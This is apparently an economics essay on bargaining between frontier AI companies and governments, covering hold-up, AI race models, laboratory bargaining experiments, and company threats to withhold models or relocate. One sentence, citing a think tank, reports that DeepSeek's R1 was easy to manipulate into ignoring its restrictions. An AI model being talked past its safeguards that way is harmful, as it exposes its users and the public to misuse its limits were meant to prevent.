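Contracts are the usual remedy for hold-up, and in theory some can protect an investment that raises the investor's own value even if the parties can renegotiate. An investment made to suit the other side seems harder to protect. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares AI agents with people in a game where a seller can pay to adapt a product for one buyer. Without a contract, the seller adapted the product in 41.5 percent of the human pairs, although theory predicts that none should. When the buyer had an option to buy at $15,000 and no sale was possible otherwise, the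 seller did so in 90.9 percent of the pairs. The AI agents never adapted the product without a contract and always did with the option. When the parties could renegotiate the option, it still increased investment among people, but the agents stopped investing altogether. Governments can usually reopen their own contracts, by passing a law if necessary. If companies calculate the way the agents did, a government's promise of a price will do little to encourage them to adapt their models to its needs.

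Hold-up can also discourage a government or its contractors from building on a company's model. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which outside developers build software on an AI company's platform and the company captures much of the value they create. The developers invest more when they can move their work to another platform, but still less than would be best for everyone, because some of the benefit goes to other developers. Similarly, a ministry that wants its contractors to use a model well benefits if they can switch to another.

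Fallbacks affect what a company builds as well as how much. In *When Does Competition Lead to Efficient Investments?*, Chatterjee and Chiu distinguish a specific investment, which is valuable to only one buyer, from a general one, which is worth less to that buyer but has the same value to every buyer. Suppose a system designed for the ministry would raise the value of the deal by $10 million a month and do nothing for the company's other business, while a stronger general model would raise the value of each by $8 million a month. The company gets half the gain from the first, $5 million, and all the gain from the second, $8 million. If each costs $7 million, the company builds the general model, although the specialized system would be better for the two sides together.

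### Being ahead of a rival

Suppose a second developer now offers the ministry a model worth just as much as its current supplier's, and either developer could earn $30 million a month by selling the same computing power elsewhere. The ministry can make them compete until the price is barely above $30 million, and it keeps almost $70 million. If one of them then builds a model worth $10 million more, it can charge $40 million, because the ministry would do no better with the other. The developer keeps the full $10 million, whereas it would have kept half as the only supplier with unchanged fallbacks.

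Competition between suppliers therefore cuts each company's share but increases the reward for being ahead. If the better model costs $8 million a month, a lone developer would not build it. A developer with an equal rival would, as long as it expected the rival not to build one. If both build it, neither can charge extra, and the ministry gets a model worth $10 million more while the developers together spend $16 million a month. A government that keeps several suppliers gets better terms, but it may also cause a race in which the companies spend money they would otherwise have saved.

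How much a lead is worth depends on how long it lasts. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that Nvidia and the big cloud companies have multi-year chip supply contracts that newcomers can't quickly copy, but that AI models have no such lock-in. The RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) points out that a capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. In the first of the three cases, the company's return would fall from $14 million to $10 million once a rival's model had restored the ministry's fallback. If building the model cost $12 million, the lead would have to last at least half the model's life for the company to recover that cost.

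Short-lived leads affect the pace of capability building in two ways. A lead that disappears after a few months earns less, so companies have less reason to invest in one. But a company whose prices and loans already depend on being ahead has to keep releasing better models, whereas one with locked-in customers could slow down.

### Race models

In these examples companies compete by spending more, but they can also get ahead by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI,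 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to another.

Suppose no team knows how capable it is, and one team considers cutting its safety level s slightly. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50 percent, while five teams choose one fifth, so the probability is 80 percent. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

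Governments affect e, which is small for a company that can lose the race and still sell its second-best model, and large for one that expects the ministry to give all its business to the winner and contractors to do the same. Governments also affect what companies know about each other. In the model, the probability of disaster rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if each of the two teams learns its own capability, and it is also 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A rule requiring companies to publish their progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, at least in a model this simple, where teams race once and cannot agree to slow down.

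Secrecy has a different effect in models where companies can agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can hold back together, but a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. A company that withholds a model from a government to gain leverage also hides how far ahead it is, which may make rivals less willing to slow down.

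More recent models come close to the case in which the company builds at a joint loss. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When an industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) has a negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition pushes firms to invest as fast as possible in projects they expect to lose money on.

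Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power they spend on capability research at the level best for the labs together, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be about 4 percent. Gan attributes the racing labs' speed mainly to two causes. Each lab wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. If Gan removes the contest for the prize before the second cause, over 90 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. The contest accounts for less in the reverse order, and its average share over the two orders is 65 percent. That average falls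 to 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the rivalry so that the companies choose to go that fast. The calculation shows how much rivalry such a race would require, but it can't show that companies are in one. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of rivalry produces the assumed speed.

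Gan's model shows how much the reward for being first matters. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. A single lab that slowed down would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only partway. Gan also expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on development speed.

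### Harm to people outside the deal

S includes only what a deal is worth to the company and the government. If a better model costs $8 million a month and raises S by $10 million a month, the two sides together gain $2 million a month. If releasing it sooner also causes $5 million a month of expected damage in other countries, the world as a whole loses $3 million a month, but neither side has a reason to take that damage into account. S should include damage to the government's own citizens, but only to the extent that the government cares about it.

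Several race models show the same omission. In the two-player version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, both players lose the same amount in a disaster, so their combined loss is twice what either one considers. The paper concludes that even companies that take their own ruin into account will deploy too early. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' payoffs and leaves out consumers and everyone else's losses. Counting other people's losses might make the best pace slower still, but counting the customers who would have to wait for better products and medicines could make it faster.

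### Would a threat of takeover slow companies down?

A company that expects a government to seize its best model has a reason not to build it. Milder forms of taking, such as taxes, may have the same effect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax on AI could slow investment, and that companies might move data centers, model training or reported profits to countries with lower taxes. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop AGI with shareholders from many countries, under rules that reduce the risk of expropriation. No formal model yet seems to combine the risk of government seizure with investment in frontier AI, so the size of the effect is unknown.

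A small, constant risk of government takeover hardly affects the company's decision to build. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the government takes over the company and pays its owners half of what their share is worth. If the new model makes the company hard to replace, its share rises from $60 million to $74 million a month. The takeover risk reduces that gain from $14 million to $13.7 million, so the company still builds at a cost of $12 million.

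The result changes if the better model itself makes a takeover more likely. Suppose building it raises the chance from 5 to 20 percent. The company then puts its existing business at risk as well as the new model, so its expected gain falls to $8.1 million and it doesn't build. But if greater capability made the company harder to take over, and building reduced the chance from 20 to 5 percent, the gain would be about $18 million, and fear of a takeover would lead the company to build faster.

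Building capabilities faster could strengthen or weaken a company's fallback position. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a government acting because a company is 90 percent of the way to a dangerous technology, in which case progress attracts the takeover. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), a former technical worker at a frontier lab, assumes that a government with enough at stake will change any laws that stand in its way, which would make legal protection a weak defense. But Porcaro also mentions that engineers could leave after a seizure. The more a company's capability depends on them, the less a government gains by taking it.

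The amount of compensation matters too. American law requires just compensation, but Porcaro suggests that at Anthropic this might cost far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company hoped to list its shares. Two special shares with no claim on profits will control the company. A government might seize only those two, leaving the other shareholders with stock in a company that the government ran. Porcaro thinks courts might be skeptical and that such a seizure is unlikely soon. He also argues that the prospectus may omit this risk, so a high share price would not prove that investors had considered it and judged it small.

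Companies also differ in how long they need to earn their money back. A data center takes years to pay for itself, and its owner has to worry about every government that holds power in that time. A model that brings in most of its revenue within a year is exposed for much less time. A threat of takeover may therefore lead a company to spend less on data centers and hurry to release its next model, much as the owner of an oil well might pump faster if they expected to lose it.

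## Laboratory experiments on threats and outside options

The formulas in the last two sections assume that bargainers get everything their fallbacks allow. Economists have tested this since the early 1980s by giving pairs of people a sum of money to divide and varying what each receives if they fail to agree. A better fallback brings a larger share in these experiments, but the gain is usually smaller than the theory predicts.

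### Dividing ten pounds

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, had 176 people, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, divide £10 in pairs. Each player first earned a fallback by spending five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, which paid 15 pence a string. One player in each pair had shorter strings and nearly always earned the higher fallback. Both players then saw both fallbacks. Half of the participants each made a single demand, as in Nash's explanation of his rule, and got only their fallbacks if the two demands totaled more than £10. The other half had two minutes to exchange offers. Everyone bargained five times with anonymous opponents and took home between £13 and £19 on average for about an hour and a half.

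The last two rows of the table show how much the players responded to changes in the two fallbacks, as a share of the response that Nash's formula predicts.

| | One demand each | Two minutes of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agreed | 62% | 80% |
| Even splits among agreements, neither fallback above £5 | 54% | 42% |
| Even splits among agreements, one fallback above £5 | 5% | 8% |
| Response to fallbacks, neither above £5 | 27% | 67% |
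| Response to fallbacks, one above £5 | 70% | 82% |

Much of the shortfall comes from pairs who split the money evenly when neither fallback exceeds £5. An even split then leaves both players at least as well off as no deal, and many pairs settle on it although one player could have held out for more. When one fallback exceeds £5, even splits nearly disappear and the fallbacks affect the outcome much more, because a player who can get £6 by refusing, for example, would lose £1 by splitting evenly. If the players can also exchange offers, the remaining gap between 82 and 100 percent is small enough to be chance. The other estimates are rough, since the 27 percent could be anywhere from 1 to 53 percent and the 67 percent anywhere from 40 to 94.

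Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs*, drew the fallbacks at random, between 5 and 45 percent of the sum to be divided. Players responded about half as much as predicted, and neither practice nor moderately larger stakes changed this. Risk aversion cannot explain the result, but a simple model in which people care about the other player's payoff can. Perhaps people hesitate to use an advantage they got by luck. Feltovich later tested this and found that players responded slightly more to fallbacks they had earned than to ones he had assigned.

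### Options that a bargainer would not take

In these games, players received their fallbacks whenever they failed to agree. Outside options, which players receive only if they choose to leave, should matter less. Economists also call the outside option principle deal-me-out, and the older practice of putting outside options into Nash's formula split-the-difference. If two people are dividing £10 and one could leave for £4, split-the-difference gives that player £7 and deal-me-out gives £5.

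Deal-me-out predicted the outcomes better in the 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2015) found the same for agreements that nobody enforces. It assumed that people are honest but find it a burden to resist the temptation to break their word. It adapted each rule to this setting in two ways, and a version of deal-me-out that allowed for temptation clearly performed best.

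The theory predicted better than a rival rule, but it did less well in a broader test. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) combined different outside options with different degrees of impatience, risks that the talks would collapse and first movers. The results largely refuted the theory's exact predictions. Players without an outside option asked for more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behavior changed in the predicted direction, but by only 48 to 88 percent of the predicted amount, depending on which offers or payoffs are measured.

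### Deals that fail

In the 2017 experiment, each pair's combined fallbacks were worth less than the £10 they were dividing, so every pair could gain from a deal. The fallbacks came to about £6.90 on average, leaving about £3.10 to gain. Yet 38 percent of the pairs who made single demands failed to reach a deal, as did 20 percent of those who could exchange offers. When pairs who could exchange offers failed to agree, two-thirds of the players had made no offer in the last thirty seconds, so the deadline was probably not the main cause.

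A good fallback can also destroy a deal. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1995) had one player claim a share of a sum while the other either claimed a share too or opted out for a fixed payment. If the second player opted out, the first got nothing. If both made claims that fitted within the sum, each got their claim plus half of what was left over. If the claims exceeded the sum, both got nothing. Second players usually stayed in when the fixed payment was small but often opted out when it was larger, and the pair lost a deal that would have been better for both. The paper argues that this happens because trial and error teaches people to claim a large share more effectively than it teaches them to keep the other player from opting out.

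An AI company with many private customers is in a similar position to the player with the large payment. It may leave a government contract that would have benefited both sides, because staying risks a clash and leaving is nearly as good. A government with several approved suppliers can do the same.

Overconfidence makes bargaining failure more likely. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) had people perform either an easy or a hard task and then bargain in pairs over a sum that depended on how well they had done. The easy task gave people a higher opinion of their performance relative to others, and bargaining failed more than three times as often after it as after the hard one. A company that has just released the best model on the market, or a ministry that has just won a court case, may be similarly overconfident.

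### What people consider fair

Fairness norms can lead people to accept less than they would get by refusing a deal. In a 1982 experiment that Anbarci and Feltovich review, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer gave one player in each pair a fallback worth about four-fifths of the sum and the other almost nothing. Many pairs still split the money evenly. The players sat face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, which probably made it embarrassing to insist on more. In 1985, Hoffman and Spitzer tested the effects of assigning the better position through a game of skill and of telling players that it was acceptable to use it. Players took advantage of their position only when both conditions held, and the permission mattered more than the game.

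Fairness also affects how the other side reacts to a demand. In an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, one player proposed a division and the other could accept it or leave both with nothing. Players rejected a demand for 80 percent much more often when the proposer's only other choice was an even split than when it was to take everything. In AI disputes, the obvious comparison is the terms that a competitor has accepted. If a ministry agreed to a clause letting one developer limit the use of its models, it would probably meet more resistance when it refused the same clause to another developer.

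In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2015), pairs chose between an equal contract and unequal ones that paid more in total. Many gave up equality for the larger total, and more did so when the unequal contract paid one player even more. Pairs chose the equal contract most often when it was a compromise between two unequal contracts that favored different players.

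Even preparing a better fallback can cause offense. Morita and Servátka (2014) studied a seller who could spend money to improve his outside option without adding to the value of the trade. In theory, he should do so because it strengthens his position. But buyers could see the investment as opportunistic and become less generous, which could leave the seller worse off than if he had not invested. An AI company that builds a data center abroad for business reasons might therefore get a better reception at home than one that builds it as leverage.

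### Investing before the bargain

In hold-up experiments, one player can pay to make the trade more valuable before the bargaining starts. In *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004), Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek tested the prediction that this player invests fully when the other has an outside option good enough to affect the split. The investors spent less than would have been best for the pair. When the option was too poor to affect the split, they underinvested by less than predicted. The outside option therefore made less difference to investment than the theory predicts.

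The same economists had previously varied what the investor would get without a trade. In theory, raising an impasse payoff adds the same amount to the investor's share whether or not they have invested, so investment should stay the same. If the investor has an outside option good enough to affect the split, they get the value of that option however valuable the trade becomes, and have no reason to invest. In *On the relation between asset ownership and specific investments* (2001), Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof found that people's investments moved in line with these predictions but were higher on average. The other players thought larger investments were fair and deserved a reward, and the investors invested more because they expected this.

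Other experiments point to fairness as the main reason for the extra investment. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) conclude from several experiments that two explanations theorists have proposed, the investor's reputation and private information about the investment, do not explain enough of it. They also cite Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson's 2004 experimental finding that investing beforehand led to better bargaining. Free conversation may not always help the investor. Anbarci and Feltovich suggest that it could let the stronger player argue for a larger share, but could also make the players feel closer and push them toward an even split.

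Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem*, had 490 participants play a game in which one side's investment directly benefited the other. An option contract raised investment significantly, although under standard theory it should be useless if the two sides can renegotiate it. The people in the earlier comparison with AI agents responded similarly. If company managers do too, a government's promise of a price may be worth more to a company than the theory predicts.

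### From students to ministries

Under the formula, the ministry's threat to forbid contractors to use the company's products moves $7.5 million a month from the company to the ministry. Neither side's fallback is worth more than half of the deal, so the threat would move about $5 million if the two sides responded like the students who exchanged offers, and about $2 million if they responded like the students who made single demands.

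The incentive to build for leverage also shrinks. The company that made itself hard to replace gained $14 million a month from a model that cost $12 million. Of that gain, $5 million came from the larger deal and $9 million from the change in fallbacks. If the company got only 67 percent of the $9 million, it would gain about $11 million in total and would not build the model. It would break even at 78 percent, which is well within the experiment's margin of error, so the experiments make overbuilding less likely but don't rule it out.

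Some differences between the laboratory and a real dispute would bring the real outcome closer to the formula. The students knew they had £10 to divide, so they could see what an equal split was. A government cannot work out an equal split if only the company knows how much it gains from the deal. Executives answer to shareholders and officials answer to voters, which gives both the kind of permission to bargain hard that Hoffman and Spitzer's players needed. Officials may also feel less gratitude for a company's investment, because the one negotiating the renewal may never have met the people who adapted the model.

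Private information, by contrast, gives each side more room to misjudge the other. The players in hold-up experiments usually know each other's payoffs, but Sloof points out that parties to real contracts usually have some private information. He quotes the economist James Malcomson, who notes that a firm may not know what its employee's outside option is worth, partly because it does not know how much the employee enjoys the job. A ministry has the same difficulty judging a developer's claim that it would rather lose a contract than change its policy. Failures could therefore be more common than the 20 percent in Aberdeen, although governments and companies have months to reach a deal, rather than the two minutes the students had.

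The experiments provide the least evidence about threats that damage the other side. The students could improve their own fallbacks by working harder, but they could not reduce an opponent's. They also had no reputation to protect, since they bargained only a few times and with strangers. A ministry that bans a company harms it deliberately, and other companies are watching. If buyers turn against a seller who merely improves his own position, a banned company may well resist for longer than is in its financial interest.

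## Company threats: withheld models, market exit and relocation

A frontier AI company can take something away from the government it is bargaining with, most simply by keeping a new model out of the country. Europeans have often waited longer than Americans for new models, but it is harder to say how often companies meant the delay as pressure on a government.

### Late releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the GovAI study, found that 11 percent of 375 model releases reached the EU later than the US or never, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. The study also looked for the causes of 68 delays and non-releases. The percentages work out to about 41 releases for the EU and 26 for the UK, so the 68 cases seem to combine the two, and a model that came late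 to both would count twice.

Based on public sources, the researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The study has not been formally peer reviewed. The main public source for many delays is probably the company itself, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) discusses products that were delayed in the EU in 2024. The explanation was the Digital Markets Act (a competition law for the largest platforms) for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for Meta. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models only began in August 2025.

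A late release is a threat only if it comes with a demand, such as changing a particular rule before the company will release the model. A company may instead be waiting for its lawyers. Release dates alone can't show which is happening, but the trend looks more like legal caution. Delays became rarer over the years, and no publicly released model came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026, when the AI Act's duties already applied. Companies that used delays to fight the Act would probably have delayed more. The trend may still change. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers also warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

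The delays also did Europe little harm, at least at the frontier. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but developers there could use the model through its programming interface on the same day as Americans. By the formula for threats, a company gains from withholding a model only if the other side loses more than the company does.

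Even so, a delay can influence regulators unintentionally. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, who wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. The EU was already working on the Digital Omnibus, which would make its data rules easier for AI developers to follow. If regulators expect strict rules to cause delays, companies get some of the benefit of threatening a delay without doing so.

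### Threats to leave

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, as *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. These changes met most of the regulator's demands.

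In May 2023, two months after the Italian order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. The EU was still drafting the law, and Altman worried that it would class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, publicly compared the threat to blackmail. Within days Altman withdrew it, writing that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The final law, adopted in 2024, did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves and gave them a separate set of duties. OpenAI had lobbied for something like this, but France, Germany and Italy had also pressed for lighter rules on such models, so the threat may have had no effect.

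Meta went further in 2024 and withheld a product. It wanted to train its models on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users, and in June the Irish data protection authority asked it to wait. In July Meta announced that it would not release its coming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, saying the rules there were too unpredictable. In December the EU's data protection authorities issued an opinion that left companies some room to train on personal data without consent. Meta started training on Europeans' public posts in 2025, after giving users a form for objecting. Both sides had compromised, and Meta had got most of what it wanted. Yet the license for its next multimodal models, released in April 2025, still excluded Europeans. Either Meta wanted more than permission to train, or it had been protecting itself from lawsuits. Withholding the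 models also cost Meta little revenue, because it gave them away.

The third dispute was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, so moving would not exempt a company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed a milder transparency law a year later. The state yielded, but investors, members of Congress and much of the technology industry had also opposed the bill, and Newsom's stated objection was that it singled out large models whether or not they were used for anything risky.

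In 2025 OpenAI, which began as a charity, needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan to turn its business into a more conventional company. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state blocked the plan. OpenAI denied that it intended to leave. In October both attorneys general let the plan go ahead on conditions, including that the charity keep control and that OpenAI stay in California. Altman said he had told California's attorney general that the company would not threaten to move. The condition that OpenAI stay suggests that officials had at least considered the possibility that it would leave.

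OpenAI did not leave in any of these disputes, and the only company that withheld something gave up little revenue by doing it. Companies do sometimes carry out such threats when they care more about the precedent than the product, as news platforms have in Australia and Canada. The AI cases do not show that the warnings changed any law, because there are too few of them and the governments were also under other strong pressures.

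### Asking for rules instead

By late 2026 the largest developers were asking for rules that OpenAI might once have warned against. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on additional safeguards for the most powerful AI systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI proposed different ways of stopping dangerous AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the proposals the two companies sent in October. Anthropic's proposal would let the attorney general ask a court to suspend the release, internal use or further development of a model if independent evaluators confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI's would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a danger appears.

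At the end of November the requests became more urgent. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government authority to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. There were no new laws by then, so the companies had not yet had to follow the rules they requested.

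In race models, a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. A rule that binds them all removes most of that loss, so a company might want one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, instead calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. On either account, a company has no reason to leave a country that adopts such a rule if the rule also binds its competitors.

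The companies still disagree about particular bills. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. A joint exit would put much more pressure on a government than a single company's departure, but companies that can't agree on a bill are unlikely to agree to leave a market over it. Coordinating an exit might also break competition law.

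Companies have also begun to withhold models over safety concerns that have little to do with bargaining. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released some models, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to selected organizations. Axios reported that many employees of both companies believe the most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. A government that can't get such a model may suspect a negotiating tactic, and it can do little to check because the company knows much more about the danger.

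### What a company can move

A threat to relocate is aimed at a company's home government, since the company can stop selling in a foreign country without moving. Relocating lets it avoid only rules that apply because of where it is based, such as taxes, corporate law and export orders. California's SB 1047 would have applied based on where customers were, as does the EU's AI Act, which covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

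Customers are the easiest part of the business to keep after relocating, because the company serves them over the internet. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to a summary of its listing documents by East Money (2026), a Chinese financial news site. But about 47 percent of its sales went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, American companies that the US government could pressure even after Anthropic had left.

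A company can open offices abroad and offer its staff jobs there, although some would resign rather than move. Anthropic already has offices in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* notes that the company's prospectus lists "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" among the risks of hostile government action. Such actions would hurt the company but make a foreign office more useful, because the affected staff could work there.

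A model's weights are files that a company could copy to another continent in hours or days, so the obstacle to moving them is legal. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend two models shows that the US government can restrict even who uses a model, and moving the weights abroad would be a more obvious export.

Chips are the hardest part to move. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that it has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, including at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. (Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion.) It must pay many parts of this whether or not it uses the capacity. The contracts tie Anthropic to suppliers that Washington regulates, but they don't alone tie it to the United States, because these suppliers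 also have data centers in other countries. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that future export controls on chips could limit where it and its partners can build.

In 2026, after the June order, Austria reportedly urged the EU to explore giving Anthropic a stronger presence in Europe, with predictable law as the attraction. Toma points out that the company could move its offices, employees and legal headquarters and still depend on American chips and cloud providers. He writes that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier computing power, and that American companies run about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. A government can keep leverage over a company by controlling just one thing the company can't do without. A European branch that kept earning money during a dispute with Washington would help Anthropic a little, but it would not give the company a good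 outside option until Europe had enough computing power of its own.

A home government may also pursue a company that has already left. Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent start-up that was founded by Chinese entrepreneurs and had moved abroad. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports that China also investigated Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad for possible export control violations. In June China tightened its rules on foreign deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. The order makes moving less attractive to other Chinese founders, because foreign buyers will now pay less for a company they might have to give back. American developers have more of their staff and assets at home than Manus had, so Washington would probably find it easier to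 stop them from leaving.

### Europe's powers and its alternatives

The EU had no AI law to enforce when Altman made his threat in 2023, but it now has several ways to respond. The Commission can start with a binding request for information, and refusing one is enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). If the answers are insufficient, its AI Office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq. As a further step, the Commission can restrict the model or fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover. In August 2026, developers of some of the world's most advanced models received requests for information, including a set on safety and security.

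Some practices carry a larger penalty. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used another law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. An AI developer that withdrew its staff from Europe would still need app stores and search engines to reach Europeans, and the companies that run those have far more to lose by leaving.

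Andrš argues that keeping a model in-house may not avoid the law either. The Commission claims it can enforce the AI Act from the testing phase onward if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules don't cover research, testing and development. Until a court decides, a company that withholds a model from Europe can't be sure that European rules don't apply to it.

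It is less certain that the EU would use these powers fully. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the AI Office as a whole has about 125. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes lawmakers and experts who doubt that Brussels wants a conflict with the developers, most of them American. The EU also needs access to the models it is supposed to judge, and after the US export orders it took months to test Anthropic's Mythos.

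A ban or a departure hurts Europe less if there are good substitutes. If one American developer left, its customers could switch to another. They could also switch to open-weight models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, writes that Chinese laboratories produce open models close to the frontier at a fraction of American computing costs, but warns that these models have weaker safeguards and that one of them, DeepSeek's R1, was easy to manipulate into ignoring its restrictions. OpenAI told California that a developer can't always shut down copies of an open model that run on other people's computers. This is a safety problem, but it also means that no company or foreign government can take away a copy that a European ministry already runs.

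Access to future versions is less certain because Chinese officials have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and others whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models, possibly including open ones. According to The Decoder, Europe's own developers are largely uncompetitive, apart from the French company Mistral. The EU wants to build data centers for training frontier models, but construction will not start before 2027. In the meantime, its main strength in a negotiation is its market of about 450 million consumers.

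Threats may speed up the search for alternatives. The brief shutoff of American models in 2026 increased Europe's desire for its own AI, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. A company that threatened to leave would probably have the same effect. Every alternative that Europe built in response would improve its fallback position and weaken the next threat.

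### When leaving pays

Suppose a company has revenue of $40 billion a year, $8 billion of it from the EU. A fine of 3 percent of global turnover would cost it $1.2 billion. If it leaves the EU to avoid the fine, it loses the profit on $8 billion of sales. Over a single year, leaving costs less than the fine only if the profit margin on those sales is below 15 percent, because 15 percent of $8 billion is $1.2 billion.

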